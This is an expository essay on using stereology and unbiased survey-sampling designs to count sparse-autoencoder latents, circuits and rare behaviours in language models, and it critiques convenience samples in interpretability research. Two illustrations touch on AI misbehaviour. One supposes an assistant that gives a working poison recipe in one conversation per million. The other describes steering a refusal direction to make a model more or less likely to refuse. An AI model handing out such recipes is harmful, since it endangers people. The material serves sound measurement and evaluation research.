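# Unbiased sampling designs for counting features, circuits and rare behaviours in large neural networks

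## Features, circuits and stereology

Stereology is the branch of microscopy that estimates how many objects a solid contains, such as the cells in a region of the brain, from a small number of randomly placed samples. Anatomists need it because a brain region holds too many cells to count. Researchers who study large neural networks have a similar problem. They might want to know how many of a model's internal parts respond to dangerous chemistry, for example, but nobody can inspect all the parts. In practice they inspect a few, often the ones that look interesting. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, points out that many findings about the insides of models rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which leaves room for cherry-picking. Whether a randomised sample could give a trustworthy count, as it does for cells, depends a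 good deal on what researchers are trying to count.

### What there is to count

A language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One number in the list, the output of a single neuron, might be large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, which would make that neuron easy to interpret. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so researchers have turned to patterns across many neurons.

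A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a pattern of activations. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict whether the property is present, and that changing its strength change the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, researchers found a refusal direction in activation space, and by shifting a model's activations along it they could make the model more or less likely to refuse a request.

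A common tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In one widely used version the two steps are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the list of activations for one token, the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b come from training, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as it can, by minimising the squared distance between them. Each position in z is a latent, that is, one entry of the dictionary. The list z can be far longer than x, because only k of its entries are active at a time. The best-known latent comes from the AI company Anthropic and corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall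 that by manipulating it the company produced a chatbot that worked the bridge into all its responses.

Writers in the field often use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, and Peng and colleagues define a feature of an SAE as the value that a latent computes. For counting, it helps to distinguish the two. A latent is a row in a dictionary that somebody built, and it exists whether or not it means anything. A feature belongs to the model, and a latent is at best a candidate for one.

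Circuits are larger than features. A circuit is a part of a model's computational graph that is said to carry out a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In the standard example, two attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in the text, they raise the chance of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

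A rare behaviour is something the model does on a very small share of its inputs. Suppose an assistant gives a working poison recipe in one conversation out of a million. A tester who tries 10,000 typical conversations has a 99% chance of never seeing it.

SAE dictionaries are already too big for people to read in full. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from a single layer of GPT-4. At a minute per latent, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 130 years to go through them. About 7% of the latents were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens. An earlier SAE from another group had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Two years after Gao and colleagues' paper, Peng and colleagues still describe the features as too numerous to explain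 by hand, and the usual remedy is to have a language model write an explanation for every latent. Checking whether those explanations are right takes more work. Gao and colleagues called it extremely expensive to measure how often an explanation covers texts on which the latent stays inactive, at least with GPT-4 doing the checking. This is a strong reason to check a sample of latents carefully, provided that the sample is representative of the rest.

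### How microscopists learned to count cells

In 1847 the French geologist Achille Delesse showed the oldest result in stereology, that the share of a rock's volume taken up by a mineral equals, on average, the share of area it covers on a flat cut through the rock. Baddeley emphasises in *Stereology* that this holds whatever the mineral's shape. Counting objects proved much harder than estimating volume. A cut through a block of tissue is more likely to pass through a tall cell than a short one, so the cells on the cut are a biased sample of the cells in the block.

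Slices have thickness as well, and a cell nucleus that straddles the boundary between two slices appears in both. Abercrombie (1946), in *Estimation of Nuclear Population from Microtome Sections*, worked out the size of the error. If A is the number of nuclei visible in a slice, M the thickness of the slice and L the average length of a nucleus at right angles to it, then the number that properly belong to the slice is

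P = A × M / (L + M).

If nuclei are 10 micrometres long and slices are 10 micrometres thick, the raw count is double the true count, so an anatomist who sees 200 nuclei should report 100.

Comparing two tissues does not cancel the error either. If the nuclei swell to 14 micrometres while their number stays the same, 240 become visible, an apparent increase of 20%. A published study of the pituitary gland after removal of the gonads had recorded one type of cell increasing in both number and size and another decreasing in both. Abercrombie thought it possible that the changes in size accounted for the changes in number.

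Abercrombie's correction needs a value for L, which he obtained by measuring nuclei in slices cut at right angles to the first set. Some of these nuclei would be fragments and so look too short. He estimated the resulting error by treating nuclei as spheres or as ellipsoids that all point the same way. For 10-micrometre nuclei in 10-micrometre slices, he estimated the remaining overcount at 6%, and he expected it seldom to exceed 10%. He advised caution for nuclei of other shapes.

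The same paper contains a second method, which does not depend on the shape of the nuclei. One counts the nuclei in a slice 5 micrometres thick and in a neighbouring slice 12 micrometres thick. Both counts include the same surplus of nuclei that straddle a cut, so the difference is the number that belong to 7 micrometres of tissue. Abercrombie thought this method more laborious than the first and no more accurate in practice. The neuroscientist Robert Williams, who annotated the paper in 1998, was puzzled by Abercrombie's low opinion of the method and called it the first technically unbiased one he knew of for counting cells in slices.

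The disector was the rule that eventually caught on. It counts an object only if it appears in one of two neighbouring sections and not in the other, so tall and short cells are equally likely to be counted. It appeared in 1984 under the name D. C. Sterio, an anagram of "disector". According to Cruz-Orive's historical survey *Stereology* (2017), William R. Thompson had proposed the same rule in 1932 for counting islets in the pancreas, but the field overlooked his papers for more than fifty years.

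The disector is a method for counting objects within a sample. Estimating the total for a whole organ also requires knowing how much of the organ the sample represents. In 1986 Hans Jørgen Gundersen introduced a simple method for this, the fractionator, in which one counts the objects in a known random fraction of the whole and divides the count by that fraction. Larsen (2017), in *Using the Optical Fractionator to Estimate Total Cell Numbers*, gives the example of a fraction of 1 in 200, for which the estimated total is 200 times the count. In 1991 West and colleagues combined the disector and the fractionator in *Unbiased stereological estimation of the total number of neurons*, applying them to five subdivisions of the rat hippocampus.

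Counting in a fraction of the whole also avoids a mistake that anatomists made for years, reporting densities as if they were total numbers. Cruz-Orive recounts how this produced an apparent loss of neurons with age. Young brains shrink more than old ones during laboratory processing, which packs their neurons more tightly, so old brains can have fewer neurons per cubic millimetre even if they have lost none. The evidence for the loss disappeared once researchers corrected for shrinkage. Shrinkage does not affect a fractionator count, because it does not change how many cells are in one two-hundredth of a brain's slices.

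### Bias, variance and two kinds of inference

Suppose an anatomist cuts a brain region with 100,000 neurons into four slabs that hold 10,000, 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 of them, but has time to count only two slabs. She tosses a coin, counts the first and third slabs on heads or the second and fourth on tails, and doubles the result. Her estimate is 80,000 on heads and 120,000 on tails. Her method is unbiased because these estimates average to the true count of 100,000. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Each estimate is 20,000 away, so the variance is 20,000 squared, or 400 million.

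A colleague always counts the second and third slabs, where the cells are plentiful and easy to find. Doubling his count gives 140,000 every time he repeats the procedure, so his variance is zero and his bias is 40,000. His results look better than hers because they agree with one another, and he can't detect the bias from his own data. She can reduce her variance by counting more slabs, but he can't reduce his bias by repeating his procedure on any number of similar brains.

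Her method works because the coin supplies the randomness. She could treat the neurons as fixed, without knowing or assuming anything about their arrangement. Statisticians call this design-based inference because its validity depends on how the sample is drawn. Model-based inference depends instead on assumptions about how the population is distributed. Cell counters class Abercrombie's correction as model-based, but Cruz-Orive reserves that term for methods that treat the structure itself as random, and calls methods that presuppose a shape, such as a sphere, "assumption-based". The accuracy of both kinds of method depends on assumptions about the objects being counted.

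That belief may be justified. Bjerke, Yates and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up cell-counting efforts in neuroscience through semi-automated methods*, review a long and rather bitter argument over the two approaches. They cite a comparison in which stereology and Abercrombie-corrected counts both came very close to a full reconstruction of the cell population. Nuclei are roughly round, and anatomists can check this by looking. It is much less clear what the equivalent assumption would be for the features of a language model, or how anyone would check it. This seems the best reason to prefer a design-based count there.

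Researchers often don't use good sampling designs even when they are available. Bjerke and colleagues reviewed 1,074 estimates of cells and their parts in the basal ganglia of rats and mice, from articles published between 1980 and 2018. The articles reported systematic random sampling for only 9% of the estimates, while 60% came from preferential sampling, such as counting in one or a few sections. Even among the estimates described as stereological, a quarter came from preferential sampling.

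### Three meanings of "how many"

With a neural network, the words "how many" can refer to three different populations.

Counting the latents in an existing dictionary that have a certain property, such as responding to warnings about household chemicals, is the closest match to counting cells. (Peng and colleagues list one latent that concerns the dangers of bleach and ammonia.) Larsen requires that the whole structure be available and that one can section all of it. A dictionary meets the equivalent condition because every latent has a row number and a computer can draw rows at random. The list of rows is then the sampling frame, the list through which every latent can be reached. One still has to multiply the sampled proportion by the right total. If 10% of the about 12 million live latents in the 34-million dictionary had the property, the count would be 1.2 million. Applying the same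 10% to all 34 million rows would give 3.4 million, the same kind of error that anatomists made with densities.

Even a random sample of a dictionary's rows cannot show how many features the model has in total, because it gives no count of the features the dictionary leaves out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so the reconstructions were missing much of what GPT-4 uses. There is also some doubt whether features come in whole numbers. Circuits raise much the same difficulty, because nobody has a list of them either.

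The third population is conversations, which lie outside the network. How often a model gives out poison recipes is a rate for a particular stream of conversations. That rate can change when different people start using the model, even if its weights stay the same.

No published study appears to apply stereology by name to the inside of a neural network, though neural networks have been applied to stereology. *Iterative Deep Learning Based Unbiased Stereology With Human-in-the-Loop* (2019) used one to automate cell counts in mouse brains. Any stereological design for counting latents or circuits must therefore be justified by the mathematics of sampling, without a record of use to support it. Researchers do already use related kinds of sampling. To explain a latent, Gao and colleagues randomly sampled up to 16 of its activations, built an explanation from them, and tested it on another 16.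 They sampled from the texts that activate a given latent, but counting latents requires random sampling from the latents themselves.

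## How a random design gives an unbiased count

To estimate how many latents in a dictionary have some property from a random sample, a researcher needs each sampled latent's inclusion probability, which is the chance that her procedure had of drawing it. She weights each sampled latent by the inverse of this probability, so a latent that had a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn counts as 10 latents. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes this weight as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents.

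### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the rule for samples in which the chances differ from one object to the next. Number the objects in the population from 1 to N, and let yᵢ be 1 if object i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The true count M is then the sum of all the yᵢ. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of object i, the estimate is

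M̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sample.

To find its average over all the samples the design could produce, let Iᵢ equal 1 when object i enters the sample and 0 when it doesn't. The estimate is the sum of Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole population, and only the Iᵢ are random. Since Iᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, its average is πᵢ, so

average of M̂ = Σ πᵢyᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = M.

The argument doesn't depend on where the objects with the property are, whether they cluster, or how many there are. The draws don't need to be independent either, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

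The anatomist who tossed a coin and doubled her count was applying this rule. Each of her four slabs had a probability of 1/2 of being chosen, so each neuron she saw counted as two. Her colleague always took the second and third slabs, so those had a probability of 1 and the others had a probability of 0. By the same rule, he should have reported the 70,000 neurons he saw, which is correct for his two slabs but leaves out the 30,000 in the other two. When he doubled his count, he was guessing that the slabs he skipped were like the ones he counted.

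The rule therefore works only if every inclusion probability is above zero and known to the researcher. If she draws her latents from a website that lists only those with a written explanation, the unlisted latents have no chance of entering her sample. Her estimate will on average be too low by the number of unlisted latents that have the property. If she instead browses and picks latents that interest her, every latent may have some chance of being chosen, but she cannot calculate the weights.

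A sample that meets both conditions doesn't have to resemble the population. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call the idea of "representativity" completely misleading, because it rests on the false intuition that a sample should be a scale copy of the population. Business surveys, for example, generally select firms with probability proportional to their number of employees. Large firms are heavily overrepresented as a result, and the weights correct for this. A researcher could likewise give a higher chance of selection to latents that look promising on a score that takes little compute, as long as she recorded every latent's chance.

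### A count from 1,600 latents

In simple random sampling, the researcher draws n of the N latents, with every possible set of n equally likely, so each latent's inclusion probability is n/N. She estimates the total number of hits (latents with the property) by multiplying the number in the sample by N/n, or equivalently by multiplying the sample proportion by N. This is why *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) treats the Horvitz–Thompson estimator as a generalisation of the sample mean.

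Suppose a researcher wants to count the interpretable latents in a dictionary of 16,777,216 (2^24), about the size of the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. The rest of the example is invented. She draws 1,600 latents at random and judges 960 of them interpretable. Each latent she draws represents about 10,486 in the dictionary, so she estimates that about 10.07 million are interpretable. At one minute per latent, the work takes about 27 hours.

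To see how far off she might be, we need the variance. Write πᵢⱼ for the chance that objects i and j both enter the sample. For designs with a fixed sample size, Tillé and Wilhelm give the formula

Var(M̂) = ½ Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)² (πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs of different objects.

In simple random sampling, two latents that both have the property contribute nothing to this sum, and neither do two that both lack it, because the difference in the first bracket is zero. There are 2M(N − M) ordered pairs with one of each kind, and for these the squared difference is (N/n)². The second bracket works out to n(N − n)/[N²(N − 1)] for every pair. Multiplying these together, and writing p for the true proportion M/N, we get

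Var(M̂) = N² × p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1).

The last factor is never more than 1. The product p(1 − p) equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so it is never more than ¼. Hence

Var(M̂) ≤ N²/(4n).

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is at most N/(2√n), or about 210,000 for 1,600 latents from this dictionary. If the true proportion is the 60% that the researcher found, the standard error is about 205,000. She would therefore report 10.07 million, with a standard error of about 0.21 million and the usual 95% interval of about 9.7 to 10.5 million.

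She could have worked out the bound before looking at any latents, since it holds whatever the dictionary contains. As a share of N, the bound is 1/(2√n), which is 1.25% for a sample of 1,600 whether the dictionary has 16 million latents or 16 billion. To halve the bound, she would have to look at 6,400 latents.

Designs with the same inclusion probabilities can have different variances. Suppose we instead included each latent independently with a chance of 1,600 in 16,777,216, which Tillé and Wilhelm list as Bernoulli sampling. Every latent would have the same chance as before, and the estimate would still be unbiased, but the sample size would vary between draws. This raises the standard error from about 205,000 to about 325,000, although the two designs differ only in the chances that pairs of latents enter the sample together.

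### When the property is rare

The bound is much less reassuring for a property that only one latent in 100,000 has. The dictionary holds about 168 such latents, and a sample of 1,600 contains 0.016 of them on average. About 98.4% of the time the sample contains none, and the estimate is zero. Nearly all the rest of the time it contains one, and the estimate is 10,486, about 62 times the true count. The estimates average out to 168, as the proof shows, but no single estimate is close to that.

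Dividing the standard error by the true count gives the relative error, which for a simple random sample is approximately

√[(1 − p)/(np)].

With p at 1 in 100,000 and n at 1,600, the relative standard error is about 790%. The researcher probably wouldn't notice, because if she finds no hits and puts her sample proportion of zero into the variance formula, she gets a standard error of zero.

For small p, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits, so getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 hits. A sample that covers a large part of the dictionary needs somewhat fewer, but she would still have to examine about 6.3 million latents, more than a third of the total. Simple random sampling therefore works well for counting common kinds of latent but is impractical for very rare ones. The problem is worse for rare behaviours, which need other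 designs.

### The fractionator and its stages

Anatomists can't usually draw cells from a numbered list, so they reach them in stages. With an optical fractionator they take a known fraction of the sections, then a known fraction of the area of those sections, then a known fraction of the depth, and count every cell in what remains. A cell enters the count only if it passes all three stages, so its inclusion probability is the product of the three fractions. Since this product is the same for every cell, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is just the count divided by it:

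M̂ = count × 1/(section fraction) × 1/(area fraction) × 1/(depth fraction).

*Modulation of the p75 neurotrophin receptor* counted a type of neuron in the basal forebrain using one section in six. Counting frames of 35 by 35 micrometres, placed at intervals of 80 micrometres in both directions, covered 19% of each section's area. The frames were 30 micrometres deep, the same as the average counting area, so the depth fraction was about 1. Multiplied together, these fractions give about 1 in 31, so the average count of 46.6 neurons corresponds to a total of about 1,460.

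The fractions can be far smaller than this. Baddeley mentions brain studies that used one part in a billion and counted only about 100 cells. To apply the method to a whole animal, he explains, one cuts it up in any way, lines up the pieces in any order, keeps a known fraction of them, cuts those into smaller pieces, and repeats until little enough is left to put under a microscope. How one cuts up the animal affects the variance but can't introduce bias. *The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient* notes that a fractionator takes a constant fraction of any series of items, not only sections.

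They could therefore be the layers of a network. The following design is a construction, since nobody appears to have published one. Imagine a model with 48 layers and a separate SAE for each, with 1,048,576 latents per dictionary in 1,024 blocks of 1,024. A researcher takes one layer in 6, one block in 128 from each of those layers, and one latent in 64 from each of those blocks. This gives her 8 layers, 64 blocks and 1,024 latents. The overall fraction is

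1/6 × 1/128 × 1/64 = 1/49,152.

If 300 of the latents have the property, she estimates 300 × 49,152, or about 14.7 million, out of some 50 million latents. This is a count of latents, and the same feature might have a latent in several layers. If the dictionaries differed in size, she would take the same fraction of each. Taking 128 latents from every chosen layer regardless of its size would give the latents unequal chances of being sampled, and she would have to weight each layer separately.

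Working in stages means she has to load and run only 8 of the 48 dictionaries, but her precision now depends heavily on which 8 she gets. In the extreme case, every latent with the property is in a single layer. Five times out of six she misses that layer and estimates zero; otherwise she estimates about six times the true number. The relative error is at least 224%, however many latents she examines in each layer.

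Anatomists face this problem when they count cells. Basler, Gerdes and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling the Mouse Hippocampal Dentate Gyrus*, estimated that counting 200 cells in every tenth section would give a relative error of about 8%, while counting 10,000 cells in every twentieth section could still give an expected error between 8% and 18%, depending on the direction of the cut. Ochs and Schipke (2021), in *A short primer on lung stereology*, recommend putting any extra effort into the early stages of sampling, for instance taking more blocks of tissue before making more measurements on each slide. For a network, this would mean sampling more layers, with fewer latents from each.

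### Random start, fixed step

At each stage of a fractionator, anatomists usually select items by systematic uniform random sampling, which means choosing one of the first k items at random and then taking every kth item after it. West (2012), in *Systematic versus Random Sampling in Stereological Studies*, compares this to picking a card at random from near the top of a deck and then taking further cards at equal intervals. Each item belongs to exactly one of the k equally likely samples, so its inclusion probability is 1/k, and the sample count multiplied by k is an unbiased estimate of the total. The anatomist's coin toss gave a systematic sample with a step of two, because it decided whether she started with the first or second slab, and she then took every second slab.

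Systematic samples are often more precise than simple random samples because they spread out. Neighbouring sections of a brain tend to hold similar numbers of cells, so a simple random sample wastes effort when it includes two neighbours and leaves a long gap elsewhere. *Single neuron activity and c‐Fos expression in the rat striatum* gives the usual rule of thumb, that the variance falls roughly as 1/n for independent samples and as 1/n² for systematic ones. By that rule, counting ten times as many sections would cut the variance by a factor of 100 with systematic sampling and 10 with independent sampling. The gain depends on the structure, however. For estimating the area of a flat shape with a grid of n points, Baddeley gives a rate between the two, 1/n^(3/2).

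Wolter (1983), in *An Investigation of Some Estimators of Variance for Systematic Sampling*, writes the variance of the sample mean as

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of the values in the population and ρ is the average correlation between two members of the same systematic sample. If ρ is negative, which happens when each sample contains a good mix of high and low values, the result is better than independent sampling would give. In large samples even a tiny ρ matters. With 1,600 latents, a ρ of −0.0003 roughly halves the variance, while a ρ of +0.001 multiplies it by 2.6.

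Unlike the sections of a brain, the rows of an SAE's dictionary have no natural order. If their order is effectively random, a systematic sample of rows will be about as precise as a simple random one. But the researcher can first sort the rows, for example by how often each latent activates, and then take every 10,486th. Every possible sample will then contain nearly the same mix of frequently and rarely active latents, which makes the estimate more precise if activation frequency is related to interpretability. In the ideal case, the sorting would put every interpretable latent ahead of every uninterpretable one. The number of interpretable latents could then differ by at most one between samples, and the estimate would always be within 10,486 of the true count, compared with a standard error of about 205,000 for simple random sampling.

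A periodic order can have the opposite effect. In Baddeley's example, every tenth serial number in an army belongs to a sergeant. Suppose the army has 10,000 soldiers and somebody samples every tenth serial number to estimate the number of sergeants. One time in ten, the sample consists entirely of sergeants and the estimate is 10,000. Otherwise, it contains none and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is correct, at 1,000, but the standard error is 3,000, compared with about 90 for a simple random sample of the same size.

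The invented network could have the same trouble. Suppose that attention in every sixth layer covers all the preceding text, while in the other layers it covers only nearby tokens. If the property occurs only in the eight long-range layers, in equal numbers, the researcher's step of six will select either all eight or none, and her relative error is again at least 224%. Drawing eight layers by simple random sampling would reduce this stage's contribution to the error to 73%. She could also choose a step that doesn't match the pattern, but only if she already knew about the pattern.

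### Estimating the error from the sample

It is harder to find out from a systematic sample how precise it was. In the anatomist's design, call the number of neurons in the first and third slabs A and the number in the other two B. She estimates 2A on heads and 2B on tails. The average is A + B, and both estimates are a distance |A − B| from it, so the variance is

(A − B)² = A² − 2AB + B².

She sees either A or B, never both. She could use a rule that gets the A² and B² terms right on average, but no rule that uses only one of the two numbers at a time can do the same for the product AB. For the same reason, no unbiased estimate of the variance exists for any systematic sample with one random start. Tillé and Wilhelm's condition requires every pair of objects to have some chance of entering the sample together, and neighbours in a systematic sample have none.

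Wolter compared eight variance formulas that people use anyway, all of them biased for some populations. When the order was random, the ordinary formula for simple random sampling did best. When the population was periodic and the step was a multiple of the period, the true variance tended to be very large, while all eight formulas gave very small values. In the army example, a sample of only sergeants has no variation, so the ordinary formula gives an error of zero.

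The remedy is to use several independent random starts. In the 16-million example, the researcher could take ten starts with a step of 104,858, which gives about 160 latents per start and 1,600 in total. Suppose the ten samples contain 91, 99, 94, 102, 96, 88, 101, 97, 93 and 99 interpretable latents. The mean is 96, and multiplying it by the step gives 10.07 million, as before. The squared distances of the ten counts from their mean add up to 182. Dividing by 10 × 9 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.42 latents for the mean. Multiplying that by the step gives a standard error of about 149,000 for the estimated total.

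The square of that standard error is an unbiased estimate of the variance, whatever the order of the rows, because the ten samples are independent repetitions. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten numbers, and the apparent improvement over 205,000 could easily be luck. Ten widely spaced samples also don't cover the list as evenly as one finely spaced sample, and Wolter warns that using several starts can make the estimate of the mean less efficient. For a dictionary this loss seems worth accepting, at least until somebody has learned how such lists behave.

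### The coefficient of error

Stereologists express the precision of a count as a coefficient of error (CE), the standard error divided by the estimate. The estimate of 10.07 million interpretable latents has a CE of about 2%. Stereologists' rule of thumb for how much to count is close to the one for rare latents. West (2012), in *Getting Started in Stereology*, explains that 100 independent observations give a CE of about 10%, and suggests planning for 150 in about ten sections to be safe. Ochs and Schipke recommend 100 to 200 counts per animal and consider more than that almost always a waste of time.

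They can accept this imprecision because animals differ. If the number of cells varies by 20% from one mouse to the next, a study gains little by measuring each mouse to within 1%, and would do better to include more mice. Ochs and Schipke advise aiming for a ratio of CE² to CV² between 0.2 and 0.5, where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation between animals divided by their mean. The counterpart for SAEs might be several dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. If their counts varied by 5%, a CE between 2.2% and 3.5% for each would be enough by this standard, and the researcher with 1,600 latents has sampled slightly more than she needs. But if she only wants to know about one dictionary, she has no such variation to compare with and has to decide for herself how precise an answer she needs.

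Anatomists normally have a single systematic series of sections, so they can't calculate a CE without making some assumption. The common solution is the Gundersen–Jensen formula, which looks at how much the counts change from one section to the next. If Pᵢ is the count in section i of the sample, then

CE = √[α(3(A − S²) − 4B + C) + S²] / ΣPᵢ.

Here A is the sum of the squared counts, B is the sum of each count multiplied by the next, and C is the sum of each count multiplied by the count two places later. S² is the noise within sections, which for cell counts equals the total count. The constant α is 1/12 if the counts change irregularly along the organ and 1/240 if they change smoothly.

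Suppose two anatomists each count a total of 100 cells across five sections. The first finds 10, 25, 35, 22 and 8, and the second finds 40, 5, 35, 2 and 18. With α set to 1/12, the coefficient of error (CE) is about 10% for the first and 30% for the second. The first series rises and falls so gently that the choice of sections hardly matters, and nearly all the error comes from counting only 100 cells. In the second series, sections just beside the chosen ones might have given quite different counts.

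Basler and colleagues tested the formula by cutting the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, into complete series of 107 to 130 sections. For every step from 2 to 20 sections, they calculated the estimate from each possible systematic sample, so they knew the true spread of the estimates. The two versions of the formula usually gave an upper and a lower limit for this spread, but they failed at steps of around 14 and 18 sections, which matched the distance between two peaks in the size of the structure. The version for irregular structures did better for the individual layers of the dentate gyrus, and the version for smooth structures often did better for the whole. Anatomists usually have to choose between the versions by judgement, because a typical data set is too small to show which is better.

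So the count in an ordinary stereological study doesn't depend on assumptions about the tissue, but its stated error does. Basler and colleagues point out that sampling an organ again independently may not be feasible, because it would have to be cut again. A dictionary is still intact after sampling, so a researcher can take ten random starts instead of one with almost no extra work, and doesn't need the formula.

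### Unbiased and accurate

Stereologists use the word "accurate" in a way that can mislead outsiders. Ochs and Schipke define accuracy as the absence of bias and keep "precision" for how closely repeated estimates agree. *Single neuron activity and c‐Fos expression in the rat striatum* uses the word for something else, calling an estimate accurate if its CE was less than half the variation between animals. Most people would call an estimate accurate if it is close to the truth. That depends on bias and variance together, since the average squared distance of an estimate from the true value is

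variance + bias².

By this measure, an unbiased estimate can be worse than a biased one. For the property that 168 of the 16,777,216 latents have, the unbiased estimate from a sample of 1,600 has a standard error of about 1,330. An estimate that is always zero is off by exactly 168, so its average squared distance from the truth is about 63 times smaller.

Unbiasedness becomes more useful as researchers collect more data. If different groups each draw 1,600 latents and publish their estimates, the average gets closer to 168 as more groups join in. After about 63 groups, it can be expected to be closer than the lazy researcher's answer of zero, which does not improve with more data. Researchers therefore have a good reason to report an estimate even when it is too imprecise to be of much use alone, provided that they include its standard error and that groups who found nothing publish too.

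The guarantee also covers only the error from looking at a sample instead of the whole. The researcher who found 960 interpretable latents may have misjudged some of them. Her 10.07 million is an unbiased estimate of the number of latents she would judge interpretable if she looked at them all.

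## Convenience samples in interpretability and evaluation

Much of the published evidence about neural networks comes from convenience samples. Researchers choose the members of these samples because they are easy to reach or look interesting, so their inclusion probabilities are unknown. One study can involve several such choices, because researchers select both the parts of the model to examine and the texts or images to test them on.

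### Choosing the texts

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually look first at the texts that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took 50,000 short fragments of web text and kept the 20 that activated each latent most strongly. GPT-4 read five of the 20 and wrote an explanation of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

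The strongly activating fragments make this test easier, since the explanation came from similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only and got significantly lower scores. They argued that these scores were too pessimistic, because most latents are rarely very active and ten random fragments (640 tokens) will usually contain no strong activation for the explanation to predict. They would have preferred random fragments if the sample were large enough. With both choices of fragments, the SAE's latents scored higher than alternatives such as random directions in activation space, especially in the early layers.

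Later work tests explanations on a wider range of texts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses texts that activate the latent at different strengths, with random texts as controls. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the numbers for each latent: 12 windows of 21 tokens around its highest activations, seven windows drawn with probability proportional to activation, and ten drawn at random. Fourteen windows are used to test the explanation, and the score is the share that a language model correctly classifies as active or inactive.

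That share depends on the mixture of active and inactive windows the designers chose, so it isn't the accuracy one would get on ordinary text. There is a good reason to include more active windows than ordinary text contains. If a latent is active in one window out of a thousand, a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right 99.9% of the time on ordinary text without having understood anything.

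### Choosing what to show

Cunningham and colleagues also show how much a reader's opinion of a dictionary can depend on which latents they see. One table lists the first five latents of a dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The explanations of these latents scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so one of them was worse than no explanation. For a case study, they found a latent that responds to apostrophes by running a sentence with an apostrophe through the model and looking for latents that were highly active there. A reader who saw only the apostrophe latent would probably think better of the dictionary than one who saw only the first five.

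Studies of circuits have to choose prompts as well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, reaches its answers. They built a more interpretable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features influenced which others on each prompt. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

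Lindsey and colleagues were helpful in publishing this figure, since most readers would otherwise have no idea how many prompts had failed. They say that the success rate is difficult to quantify precisely. The quarter refers to prompts they chose to try, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary prompts that the method would explain. Researchers tend to write short prompts with one clear answer, so the share for everyday requests may well be lower. The same caution applies to their finding that the model had features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. They add that the replacement model may have missed the features in the other half, or that the model may not always plan.

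Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives a different kind of figure, an estimate for a described population. They built similar replacements for a smaller, 18-layer model, and the largest predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a random sample of prompts. They drew the sample from an open dataset and restricted it to cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. This restriction makes the 50% hard to compare with other figures, but another group could draw a new sample from the same population and check it.

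Evaluation prompts often come from a benchmark that somebody wrote or assembled for the purpose. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes how this can mislead. A common test sentence is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". One SAE latent seemed important for this task across the whole set of sentences, but it turned out to matter only when the giver's name came first, as it does here. If half of the sentences have this order, and removing the latent lowers the model's score by 2 points on those and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 1 point, which is wrong for every sentence in the set. A benchmark with different proportions of the two orders would give a different average.

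Red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers, resemble ordinary use even less. If 40 of 500 such prompts succeed, the success rate is 8%, but a tester could halve it without changing the model by adding 500 weak prompts that all fail. Reweighting can't convert the 8% into a rate for real conversations, because almost all real conversations had no chance of being on the testers' list.

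### Studies that drew units at random

Some researchers have drawn their units at random. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could understand individual units in nine image-recognition models. In most of these models, a unit is one output channel of a layer, which responds to some pattern in the image. The study drew 84 units from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and the study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

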